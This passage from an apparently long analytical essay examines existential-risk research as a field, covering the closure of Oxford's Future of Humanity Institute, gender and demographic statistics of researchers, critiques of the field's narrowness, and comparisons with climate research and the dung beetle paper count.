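If two institutions each supply five of ten authors, the strength of their link is ln 26 ≈ 3.3. If one supplies nine and the other one, it is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. An institution scores highly if it has strong links to others that also score highly. Elite universities scored highest, and the three companies ranked much lower because their researchers mostly write with one another. Although the companies lead in output, universities connect the field, and about 96% of all the institutions belong to a single network of co-authors.

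### After the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already small when it closed in 2024. In a comment on FJehn's list in August 2023, the researcher Gideon Futerman counted 12 research staff there, leaving out doctoral students and affiliates, and 28 at CSER in Cambridge. By his count, Oxford had 30% of the researchers at Britain's two dedicated university institutes, and after the closure only CSER remained.

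The earlier estimate of 70 FTEs at seven general institutes may be too low, because CSER alone would account for 40% of it. However, the CSER figure counts people listed on a staff page rather than FTEs, and CSER may be unusually large.

The Oxford institute's closure barely changed the concentration of AI safety staff. McAleese attributes ten technical FTEs to the institute, and adding them back to the 604 would lower the share of the five largest employers from 30.0% to 29.5%. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in London in 2023, has 75 FTEs on McAleese's two lists, about six times the number of researchers Futerman counted at the Oxford institute. Britain gained far more AI safety staff than it lost, but the new staff work for a government body with a narrower remit. The Oxford institute's researchers could move between AI, population ethics and space colonisation, and CSER is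 the only other British organisation of its kind that covers so wide a range.

Headcounts also understate the loss because the institute was influential. Bostrom worked there, as did two other authors on the 2023 list, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. But its researchers may have continued their work elsewhere, so the closure's effect on the field depends on where they went. Tracing the 12 people Futerman counted would take little work and would settle the question.

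Bibliographies will be slow to reflect the change. The data from Jehn and colleagues end in July 2024, and the institute's two decades of papers will still count toward Oxford's total. Only a ranking limited to recent years would show whether the university still produces much of the research.

### Does Asia or Africa have a dedicated institution?

In their appendix, Sundaram and Mani list Kyoto University's Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability and Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity among university institutes "mainly dedicated" to existential or global catastrophic risk. Yet they also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks.

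They may have meant that neither centre has "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in its name. But neither did the Future of Humanity Institute, and a school of human survivability presumably studies threats to human survival. A better objection would be that the two centres work mostly on other subjects, which their publications or teaching could show. In that case, the centres belong in the appendix's other group, where existential risk is one focus among several.

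Asia also has organisations that specialise in AI. McAleese's lists include Concordia AI, the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association and Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Together they have 45 FTEs, or 4% of the total for both lists. The real share must be higher because other Chinese groups are missing. Some of these organisations' work does not concern existential risk, which is also true of many Western organisations on the lists.

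The statement is better supported for Africa. The only African entry in the appendix is the African Centre for Disaster Studies, which Sundaram and Mani do not describe as mainly devoted to global catastrophes and whose name suggests that it covers disasters of every size. McAleese's lists include no obviously African organisation. This is weak evidence, since a search that missed openly declared AI safety groups in China could also have missed a small institute in Nairobi or Cape Town, but it is consistent with the handful of African papers in Scopus.

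## Who are the researchers, and does their makeup affect the research?

About three quarters of the people who write about existential and global catastrophic risk are men, according to Jehn and colleagues. In the food security cluster the figure is about 85%, and the clusters on foundations, AI and risk management are also heavily male. Only pandemics and biotechnology come close to equal numbers of men and women. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman.

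Pandemics and biotechnology are also two of the clusters with the weakest connection to global catastrophe, so the core of the field is probably more male than the average suggests. If those two clusters hold about 150 of the 1,105 documents, and half of their authors are men, the share of men in the other eight is

(75% − 0.14 × 50%) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 79%

This assumes that papers in every cluster have about the same number of authors.

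Staff lists give an even higher figure. The staff counts Gideon Futerman posted beneath FJehn's list in 2023 also recorded gender at four organisations.

| Organisation | Researchers or grantmakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | 28 | 5 |
| Rethink Priorities, a think tank (two teams) | 18 | 4 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 12 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy (AI and biosecurity staff) | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 69 | 12 (17%) |

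These were quick counts that give a director and a new recruit the same weight, and they depend on who counts as a researcher. For example, CSER's seven full-time staff who weren't researchers were all women, so women made up 34% of its full-time staff overall.

Futerman's numbers also imply that 10 of the 16 former researchers listed on CSER's website were women, compared with 5 of the 28 current ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. Women may have left sooner, or the centre may have hired more of them in its early years, and its employment records would show which.

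### Guessing gender from first names

Jehn and colleagues inferred authors' gender from their first names using gender-guesser, a program that looks up whether a name usually belongs to a man or a woman. They accept that the program will get some individuals wrong, but say this doesn't matter because they report only totals. That is true only if the program mistakes as many women for men as men for women.

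Some names don't reliably indicate gender. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet, because the clues are in the characters. Other authors, such as R. Grieve on the 2023 list, publish under initials. Jehn and colleagues don't say how many names the program failed to classify. Suppose it failed on 20 authors out of 100 and found 60 men and 20 women among the rest. The reported share of men would be 75%, but if half of the unclassified authors were women, the true share would be 70%.

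The program also has no category for non-binary people, who made up 4% of respondents in a 2024 survey of effective altruists. This error is too small to change the overall picture, but it leaves non-binary people out of the statistics.

It is also unclear whether the 75% counts each person once or once per paper. The difference matters in a field with a few very productive men. For example, a set of papers might list 100 author names, 25 of them belonging to different women. If ten men account for 30 of the other 75 names and the rest appear once each, the papers have only 80 distinct authors, and women are 31% of them instead of 25%. Repeat counting could also explain some of the extreme figure for food security, where a small group writes most of the papers.

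None of these problems could plausibly make a field with equal numbers of men and women look three-quarters male, but the 75% figure could easily be wrong by five percentage points in either direction.

### Could chance explain the lists?

If a quarter of authors are women, and places in the top ten went to authors at random, the probability that all ten would be men is

0.75^10 ≈ 5.6%

or about one in 18, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of anything.

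The 2023 list is longer and looks more striking. It has one woman among its 25 names, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky of Columbia University, in 17th place. (The other 24 are not necessarily all men, since Jehn refers to Émile P. Torres as "they".) The probability of one woman or none is

0.75^25 + 25 × 0.25 × 0.75^24 ≈ 0.1% + 0.6% = 0.7%

The first term is the chance of no women. The second is the chance of exactly one, who could be in any of the 25 places.

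Jehn wrote that such a result was very unlikely to be luck. That is right on these assumptions, but the probability changes a lot with the share of women among the people who might have made the list.

| Share of women among possible authors | No women in 10 | One or none in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as among all authors | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 17%, as in Futerman's staff counts | 16% | 6% |
| 15%, as in the food security cluster | 20% | 9% |

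The lower rows may be the fairer comparison, at least for the top ten, because most of those authors write about food security.

The calculation also treats each place as an independent draw, although many of the authors write together. Four of the 25 were at ALLFED, and three others study the atmosphere after a nuclear war. When one member of such a group publishes often, the others tend to as well. If the 25 places amounted to only 15 independent draws, the chance of drawing one woman or none would be 8%.

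One reader attributed the absence of women such as Ajeya Cotra from the top 25 to gaps in the database rather than to the field's treatment of women. If Cotra and Jess Whittlestone, whose papers TERRA mostly missed, both belonged in the top 25, the list would have three women, and the chance of three or fewer is about 10%.

The lists therefore confirm that few women are among the most prolific authors, but they are weaker evidence that women are scarcer in that group than in the field as a whole. They also can't show why so few women are on them. A ranking by lifetime output favours people with long careers, who entered science when fewer women did. Women might also have had less access to co-authors and grants, or have left the field earlier. Another reader suggested that men in the field may be more inclined to produce many mediocre papers. Jehn replied that there seemed to be no evidence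 for this.

### How much comes from the parent fields?

Jehn and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to the disciplines the field grew out of, particularly philosophy and some sciences. They also mention biased professional networks, stereotypes about who is an expert, and a shortage of senior women as role models.

Figures for AI support the first explanation. Women receive about 20% of AI-related doctorates and hold about 20% of new faculty posts, according to an opinion article in The National (2025). The article also cites a UNESCO estimate that about a third of all researchers in science are women. In the United States, women were 26% of people hired into AI jobs in 2025 and 50% of those hired into other jobs, according to LinkedIn data that WomenTech Network has compiled.

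If a quarter of existential-risk authors came from AI and the rest from science at large, the expected share of women would be

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 33% ≈ 30%

The observed figure is about 25%. Philosophy could easily account for the remaining gap, since many of the field's authors are philosophers and Jehn and colleagues describe the discipline as highly unequal, though they give no percentage. On average, then, the field looks about as unbalanced as the disciplines it draws on.

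The share of women seems to be smaller in technical AI safety than in AI research as a whole. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 125 alignment researchers surveyed in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and the share of women was about half that among new AI PhDs. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself, recruited nearly all of the respondents through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who don't read those sites, and who may be more like computer scientists in general, were much less likely to take part.

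Newcomers are less heavily male. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four rounds of applications to its AI safety fellowship. Among applicants who gave their gender, the share of women rose from 24% in the first round to 31% in the latest, for summer 2026. Across all four rounds, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the mentors' standard for admission. That difference could easily be due to chance, so most of the gender imbalance at MATS comes from who applies.

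The latest round also provides a small test of bias in selection, because MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central, partly blinded process. The relative success of men and women hardly changed. However, only 30 women passed, too few to detect a modest bias, and the gender figures omit about 840 of the 2,210 applicants.

### Ethnicity, age, education and politics

No survey of existential-risk researchers as a whole seems to have covered ethnicity, age or politics. The nearest substitutes are the AE Studio survey and a larger 2024 survey of the effective altruism community.

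| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | About 125 |
| Men | 69% | About 90% |
| Age | Median 31 | Most under 30 |
| Left-leaning or progressive | 70% | About 55% |
| Right-leaning or conservative | 4.5% | About 3% |

Three quarters of the effective altruists described themselves as white, and 10% as Asian. The white share has fallen slightly since 2017. AE Studio gives no figures for ethnicity. MATS records applicants' race, but many answers are missing from one round and most groups are too small to compare with confidence.

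Effective altruists are only a rough guide to researchers, because most of them do something else. Only 18.5% named research as their main strategy for having an impact with their careers, and men chose it more often than women (20.2% against 14%). Combining these rates with the overall numbers of men and women gives the share of women among those who chose research:

(26.3% × 14%) ÷ (26.3% × 14% + 68.8% × 20.2%) ≈ 21%

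This is close to the figures from author names and staff lists, which suggests the survey is a fair guide to gender when limited to people who want to do research. It may be a poor guide to age and ethnicity. Senior climate scientists and nuclear specialists who write about global catastrophe are unlikely to fill in a survey of effective altruists, and including them would raise the average age.

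About 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, with Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard the most common. This high share must be partly because the movement has recruited especially actively on those campuses.

Doctorates seem to be less common among new AI safety researchers than they were in the early field. At least 29 of the 68 people (43%) on the 2013 roll call had one. In the winter of 2023–24, 10% of the people MATS admitted had a PhD, though nearly half were still studying for a degree.

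The trend among applicants is harder to establish. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified. But in its table, the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over the first four of five rounds, while the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but the percentages for that round add up to only 75%. Most likely, the breakdown omits a quarter of the applicants, many of them with doctorates.

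### The argument that a narrow field reaches narrow conclusions

Cremer and Kemp argue that anyone who defines existential risk as a loss of humanity's potential must decide which futures are worth having. In their view, the answers in the field's most widely read works are based on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermists hold that an action's effects on the far future can matter most.

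Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also connect these beliefs with a demographically unusual group, citing a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties.

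These beliefs then affect practical advice. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest risk of the coming century, yet recommends research on building advanced AI safely over delaying it or asking citizens whether they want it. Researchers in the field are often more willing to restrict dangerous biology. Cremer and Kemp suspect this is because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future these researchers hope for, while risky experiments on viruses are not. Someone who didn't want that future might give different advice based on the same evidence.

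The researchers' advice reaches governments. A report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small and unrepresentative group is gaining influence over decisions that affect everyone. In a 2024 version of the paper, they add that the techno-utopian approach suits the interests of elites who are increasing the risk.

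Futerman and colleagues (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the dominant view is wrong. They cite *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, by Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard, to support the premise that evidence for the field's basic assumptions is often thin or disputed. They argue that if several sets of assumptions are about equally reasonable, the field should pursue several at once rather than risk adopting only one. They also argue that disagreement can lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone, that a broader community can build wider political coalitions, and that nobody can be sure which ethical theory is right.

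Eighteen people signed the statement, including Beard, Maas and Jehn. They want more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and political science, and more diversity of gender, race, class, culture, ability and geography. They also accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

Beard and the consultant Suzy Levy interviewed a dozen people in the field and found many ways in which researchers can feel that they are on its margins. In its description of the project, CSER warns that this may be limiting the field's growth and creativity. A dozen interviews are too few to show how common the experience is. In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that disabled people can contribute a great deal to managing risks, even on a global scale.

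All of these arguments need a further premise to support recruiting different people, because they mostly concern a narrow range of ideas, while the statistics describe gender, age and ethnicity. Recruiting more women, for example, will broaden the ideas only if women in the field tend to think differently from men, or if mixed groups question their assumptions more.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, the kind of policy that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of avoiding. These respondents were about 90% male and mostly under 30. The result fits poorly with Cremer and Kemp's argument, because a demographically narrow group supported such a policy, although a more diverse one might have done so sooner.

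### Replies to the argument

Some defenders of the field answer that it inherited its gender imbalance from its parent disciplines. This is a good reply to the charge that existential-risk institutes are unusually hostile to women, since the field's average is close to what one would expect from those disciplines. But it doesn't address bias in the research. If a group overlooks certain questions because of who belongs to it, it will do so regardless of which disciplines its members came from.

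A more direct reply is that readers should judge arguments by their content. The accuracy of a model of how soot from burning cities cools the planet doesn't depend on who wrote it, and others can check its physics. Cremer and Kemp partly agree, writing that the unpopularity of a moral view has no bearing on whether it is true.

I think this reply works for the findings of individual papers but not for the choice of subjects. Referees can spot errors in a paper on AI, but they can't make up for a lack of papers on ecosystem collapse. Value judgements are also harder to check than claims about physics. Whether a billion years of stable, low-technology life would count as a catastrophe depends on what people want, so the range of people consulted on that question seems plainly relevant.

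On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of the pluralism statement argued that its appeals to diversity are really meant to bring in more left-wing politics, since nobody proposes to recruit Trump supporters. Another asked the signatories to specify which views deserved more attention. The first critic offered little evidence for the alleged motive, and Futerman rejected the charge. Still, AE Studio found only four conservatives among the alignment researchers it surveyed, so by this measure the group is even more lopsided politically than by gender. If diversity improves research by exposing hidden assumptions, the same reasoning seems to apply to political views, especially in a field that advises governments.

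A commenter familiar with CSER's internal discussions pointed out that some unorthodox groups are much more vocal than others, so a centre that welcomes all of them may become known for just one.

### What evidence would show an effect?

Some evidence suggests that men and women in AI safety prefer different subjects. Among 719 applicants to two MATS rounds in 2024 and early 2025, interpretability was the most male-dominated interest and AI governance the most female-dominated. Women were also more interested than men in cooperation between AI systems. A more balanced field might therefore study a somewhat different mix of topics. However, applicants' degrees may explain much of the difference, because physics graduates are mostly men and humanities graduates are more often women.

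AE Studio also found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. But the sample had nine men for every woman and included only about a dozen women. If half of a group that small agrees with a statement, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way.

Even a real difference would have a limited effect on the field's average opinion. Suppose that women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question. Raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would then move the average by

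(50% − 10%) × 20 points = 8 points

The imbalance itself makes such differences hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 60% agreement, at the usual 5% significance level, a survey with nine men for every woman would need

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 52 women

and about 470 men. That is nearly as many people as the 604 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count of technical AI safety staff. A survey of the wider field, at three men to one woman, would need only about 250 people.

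People inside and outside the field differ sharply in their opinions about existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that, on the whole, they are not concerned about this threat. The obvious explanation for the difference is that people who take the danger seriously are more likely to work on it. This self-selection makes agreement within the field weak evidence that its members are right, but it would happen whatever the field's demographic makeup.

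Showing that makeup affects findings would require a different kind of study. Researchers could give the same evidence about a risk to several panels that differed in gender, nationality or discipline, but not in expertise, and compare their estimates. Consistent differences would show that makeup affects the estimates, but not which panel was more accurate. Accuracy is harder to test because estimates of existential risk can't be checked against outcomes. The panels would have to forecast smaller events instead, such as the course of an epidemic or a failed harvest.

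CSER's director, Matthew Connelly, says that "multiple studies" show that people work more effectively when they seek out contrasting views, and Jehn and colleagues say much the same. That may well be true in general, but nobody seems to have measured how large the benefit would be in existential-risk research.

An easier first step would be to use the public dataset from Jehn and colleagues to check whether teams with more women, or with more authors from outside the United States and Britain, write about different hazards or recommend different policies from other teams in the same discipline. A difference would not prove that the authors' backgrounds caused it, but finding no large differences would make it much harder to defend the claim that homogeneity distorts the field's research.

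## How does the field compare with other fields that study risk?

The comparison with dung beetles comes from a bar chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper. The chart shows how many papers Scopus listed in August 2012 for four search terms: "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction had the fewest. The chart doesn't print the numbers, so the size of the gap can only be estimated from the bars.

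Many people know the comparison from a draft that used snowboarding instead of "star trek". *How are humans going to become extinct?*, a BBC news story republished by the Oxford Martin School, states that more papers came out "last year" on snowboarding than on human extinction. This misreads the chart, which covers everything in Scopus at that date rather than one year's output.

Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* calls Bostrom's comparison with beetle research "amusingly wrong-headed", on the grounds that somebody will always devote a career to any topic that exists. But Bostrom can want more work on extinction without thinking that beetle research is worthless. He provides a better objection in a footnote, where he grants that "a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks".

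### Counting the beetles again

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the exercise with Google Scholar. The search was run on 4 February 2019 and limited to works dated 2018 or later, so the results cover about 13 months.

| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
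| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| Those three, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and the dangers of gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

The writer also tried broader search terms for the risk papers. Shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" produced almost as many results as the beetle search, but insurers use that phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the beetle search, but nearly all of them were about natural history.

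Google Scholar's results include some works found only in other publications' reference lists, and users can hide these "citations". Hiding them cut the beetle results from 1,830 to 1,080 but hardly changed the results of the longest risk search, which went from trailing the beetle search to leading it by about 100 papers.

The lead disappeared when the writer read a sample from each search and found that many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk, while the beetle papers were all about beetles. The post doesn't give the share of irrelevant papers, but any share above about 8.5% would eliminate the risk papers' lead of 1,180 to 1,080. Jehn and colleagues discarded about two thirds of what their own search found. Discarding the same proportion here would leave roughly 380 risk papers against 1,080 on beetles.

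The outcome also depended on which hazards the writer included. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts added only 240 results, but including "nuclear war", "pandemic" or "climate change" would easily have put risk ahead.

Shackelford and colleagues respond to the beetle comparison by calling the literature on existential risk "voluminous". They include relevant work in AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy, so they aren't really contradicting Bostrom. The literature is a lot for one person to read, but small compared with beetle research. TERRA's trend line gives about 133 relevant papers for 2017, while a Google Scholar search returned 1,080 on beetles for a slightly longer period soon afterwards.

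The comparison may no longer hold if AI safety counts as existential-risk research, since large conferences accepted well over a thousand AI safety papers in 2025. A search for "human extinction" would still miss most of them.

### Climate change research

Climate change research is a useful comparison because climate change also threatens the whole world and several teams have counted the papers on it. *A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) found 406,191 publications in Web of Science through 2018. *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions* (Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues, 2024) found only 129,494 in the same database, even though its search ran three years longer, up to 2021.

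The second team, Khojasteh and colleagues, used a stricter search. They collected everything in specialist climate journals, articles with distinctive climate terms in their titles, and, from a further set of journals, articles with a looser range of terms in their titles. Callaghan's team also searched abstracts and keywords. In *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, an online newsletter article, Callaghan comments that "there is no perfect query" and names the searching of abstracts and keywords as the main reason for the difference in results.

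The article also reports that the strict search, updated to 2024, now finds more than 14,000 climate papers a year. The wider search found 201,606 papers for 2014 to 2018, or about 40,000 a year. The self-described existential-risk field published about 150 documents in 2023, so climate research is roughly 90 times as large by the strict search and 270 times as large by the wider one.

Climate research has been growing more slowly. Khojasteh and colleagues report an average of over 10% a year since 1990, but they average the rates for individual years, which gives the early years, with few papers, as much weight as the later ones. Their totals for 2010–2015 and 2016–2021 imply a lower recent rate:

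(57,351 ÷ 38,957)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.07

or 7% a year. The same method gives about 13% for the wider search, from its yearly averages for 2007–2013 and 2014–2018. Existential-risk publications grew by 23% a year from 2010 to 2023, before any corrections.

That rate is less unusual for a young subject. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016) describes an earlier period in which climate papers doubled about every four years, or 19% a year, while science as a whole took about 24 years to double. Even at 7% growth, the strict count of climate papers rises by about 900 a year, six times the existential-risk field's annual output. If climate research kept growing at 7% a year and existential-risk research at 23%, the smaller field would need more than 30 years to catch up.

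Existential-risk research and climate research also draw on different disciplines. About two thirds of the climate papers that Callaghan and colleagues found are in natural science, about a quarter are in engineering and technology, and a tenth are in social science. In existential-risk research, social science has the largest share. Part of the reason may be that climate scientists have a century of measurements to analyse, while there are no past human extinctions to collect data on.

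### Who writes about climate change?

Climate research is much more international. The Tyndall Centre's *Review of 130,000 climate change research papers in last 30 years* reports contributions from 203 countries in 2016–2021, up from 153 in 1990–2009. The higher figure must include some territories, since the United Nations has only 193 members. Poor countries that are vulnerable to climate change are still under-represented.

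Researchers in different countries also work together more than they used to. Khojasteh and colleagues calculate the ratio of international to domestic papers, which rose from 0.05 in 1990 to nearly 0.60 in 2021. In other words, the international share of all papers rose from about 5% to

0.60 ÷ (1 + 0.60) ≈ 38%

Better figures on individual authors exist for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In August 2025 it announced 664 authors and review editors for its seventh assessment report. Women make up 46% of them, compared with 33% of the 721 people appointed for the sixth. About 25% of authors on existential risk are women.

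The IPCC reports that 51% of the new group come from developing countries or countries in economic transition. Tandon (2025) reports in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for the news site Carbon Brief, that half of the authors are citizens of global south countries but only 42% work there. Of Britain's 59 authors, 28 are citizens of other countries.

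The 42% is the right figure to set beside the existential-risk literature, because bibliographies also record where people work. On the same basis, Britain and the United States together supply

(59 + 55) ÷ 664 ≈ 17%

of the IPCC's authors, compared with about 60% of existential-risk publications.

These figures make the existential-risk field look narrower than a fair comparison would, because IPCC authors are not a random sample of climate scientists. Governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people, and the panel's leaders chose fewer than one in five, with balance in mind. The share of women rose by 13 percentage points between two reports, probably much faster than among climate scientists generally.

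Politics also affects who gets onto the panel. The United States publishes more climate research than any other country, but its number of authors fell from 74 for the sixth assessment to 55 for the seventh, after the Trump administration disrupted the usual process for nominating federal scientists. A fair comparison of women's share would require using the same program to guess gender from author names on climate papers and existential-risk papers.

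### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison of climate research with existential-risk research counts both in the same database. The updated strict climate search found 179,000 papers, about 160 times the 1,105 documents that Jehn and colleagues kept. But the climate papers come from Web of Science and the existential-risk documents from OpenAlex, which returned far more documents for the same phrases. In Web of Science, Sundaram and Mani found at most 320 documents on existential or global catastrophic risk. With that figure, the ratio is about 560.

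The searches should also look in the same parts of each document. The strict climate search relies mostly on titles, while Jehn and colleagues also picked up passing mentions in full texts. Matching the methods exactly is impossible, however, because existential-risk researchers have no specialist journals whose every article could be included.

A harder problem is that the search term "climate change" names a hazard, while "existential risk" describes how bad an outcome could be. A study of a slightly earlier spring in Sweden belongs to climate research even though it has no bearing on human survival. It would be better to compare "climate change" with "nuclear war" or "pandemic", and perhaps "existential risk" with "catastrophic climate change".

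Keyword searches miss relevant papers in climate research too. Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses studies, for example on energy policy, that matter for the IPCC's work but never mention climate change. It also misses most grey literature. Their count of 406,191 papers is therefore narrow in one sense, although it is much larger than the count for existential risk.

A fair comparison of spending must separate research, such as a study of how influenza spreads, from operations, such as buying vaccines. Much of what governments spend on disasters goes to operations such as flood barriers and warning sirens, and maintaining warheads is not research on preventing nuclear war. Some spending serves both purposes. A telescope that searches for dangerous asteroids produces warnings for governments and data for astronomers, with no obvious way to divide its cost.

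Existential-risk grants pay for advocacy, training and stockpiles as well as research. Comparing all of these grants with only the research budget of another field would make the existential-risk field look too large, so a fair comparison includes only its research spending.

### The fields side by side

The table lists figures for existential-risk research alongside those for neighbouring fields. "Not researched" marks figures missing from this comparison, though they may well have been published.

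| Field and definition | Papers a year | Growth a year | Money a year | Women | Where authors work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: either standard term, OpenAlex, screened | 150 (2023) | 23% (2010–2023) | $1 billion (2025, narrow count) | 25% | 60% in the US and Britain |
| Climate change: titles and climate journals, Web of Science | Over 14,000 (data to 2024) | 7% (2010–2021) | Not researched | Not researched | 203 countries and territories (2016–2021) |
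| Climate change: abstracts and keywords too, Web of Science | 40,000 (2014–2018) | 13% (2007–2018) | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| IPCC authors: appointed panel (2025) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 46% | 17% in the US and Britain, 42% in the global south |
| Disaster risk reduction | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
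| Pandemic preparedness | Not researched | Not researched | $130 billion, with operations | Not researched | Not researched |
| Nuclear weapons: reducing the risk | Not researched | Not researched | $10 billion, with operations | Not researched | Not researched |
| Planetary defence | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

The spending figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons are the ones 80,000 Hours uses, and they include far more than research. The pandemic figure covers efforts to prevent and limit disease outbreaks of every kind.

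Title searches in Web of Science would fill many of the gaps in the first two columns, but each field would pose its own problems. "Planetary defence" has two spellings, and many relevant papers use only the term "near-Earth objects". COVID-19 would distort any growth rate for pandemic preparedness measured from before 2020. A search for "nuclear weapons" would return many historical papers, and most work on disaster risk reduction concerns floods and earthquakes that could not kill 10 million people.

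Planetary defence would probably be the most informative comparison of the four. Its researchers also study a rare catastrophe with no modern precedent, so a large difference in size between the two fields would be harder to explain by their subject matter.

### From the narrow count to the broad one

On a narrow count, existential risk ranks third in spending, with about $1 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for nuclear risk and $130 billion for disease outbreaks. A broad count puts it first, with about $141 billion, but this ranking is uninformative because the total includes spending on the other two.

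80,000 Hours' discounts for quality give a third ranking, in which all three fields are roughly level at about $1 billion each.

A broad count of publications likewise leaves the beetles far behind. A compromise would be to add only those climate papers that deal with the worst outcomes. Google Scholar's 1,080 beetle papers in 13 months are equivalent to about 1,000 a year, so the share of climate papers needed to draw level is

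(1,000 − 150) ÷ 40,000 ≈ 2%

The calculation mixes three databases and is only a rough guide, but it shows that the beetle comparison depends on how much climate research is judged to be about global catastrophe. Beetle research comes out ahead if the share is 1% and behind if it is 3%.

### Is the field neglected?

The comparisons support only the claim that few scholars write about global catastrophe as a subject in its own right. Climate research is so much larger that no reasonable correction would close the gap.

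In the 2019 forum post, the writer goes further and infers that more people are probably paid to study biological topics to which dung beetles are relevant than to study human extinction. But this compares a broad count of beetle research with a narrow count of extinction research. A fair comparison would be between beetle specialists and extinction specialists, or between everyone in the relevant parts of biology and everyone working on pandemics, nuclear war and the climate. The writer does accept that governments and others outside science probably spend much more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

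Large fields can also contain neglected topics. The climate literature contains 400,000 papers, but Callaghan and colleagues found that social scientists wrote only about 5% of those on waste and cement, even though cutting emissions from both depends partly on policy and behaviour.

A small field gives newcomers a clear advantage because colleagues have time to read new work. The field produces 150 documents a year, so a researcher can keep up by reading three a week. Keeping up with the wider climate literature would mean reading about 110 a day. Callaghan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the ratio of studies in IPCC reports to studies in Web of Science had fallen from 60% to 20%. An extra climate paper is therefore more likely to go unnoticed, though it may be just as useful to someone who finds it.

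A simple model shows what a headcount can and can't contribute. Suppose that a field's benefit grows with the logarithm of its size, a common way to represent diminishing returns:

benefit = k × ln(N)

where N is the number of people and k measures how important and solvable the problem is. One more person then adds about k ÷ N. With 2,000 people in the field, that is 21 times as much as with 43,000, roughly the narrow and broad totals for existential risk. If a tenth of the 40,000 people in government and public health who work on nuclear and biological threats do much the same job as the specialists, N is about 6,000, and an extra person adds a third as much as the narrow count suggests.

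The model is more useful when applied to one risk at a time, because a health official's work can't replace research on AI. Even then, counting people gives only N. Beetle research and extinction research could have the same N but very different values of k, which can't be found in a bibliography.

Bostrom argues that too few people pay for protection against existential risks because it is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. If that is the main reason the field is small, there may be plenty of useful work that more money could fund.

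The forum post suggests a less encouraging reason, which is that useful work is hard to find. A student who wants to study dung beetles can set traps in a nearby national park and learn established methods from a professor. In 2019, a student interested in human extinction would have found few courses, reliable methods or lists of open questions. If this is why the field is small, extra people may achieve little until someone makes the problems easier to approach. Training programmes have since made useful work easier to find in AI safety, but much less seems to have changed for subjects such as ecosystem collapse.

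Bostrom also feared that new money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. So far, this doesn't seem to have happened within the self-described field. Most of its people and money go to AI, which Bostrom gave as an example of a more important subject that researchers would find inconvenient to study.
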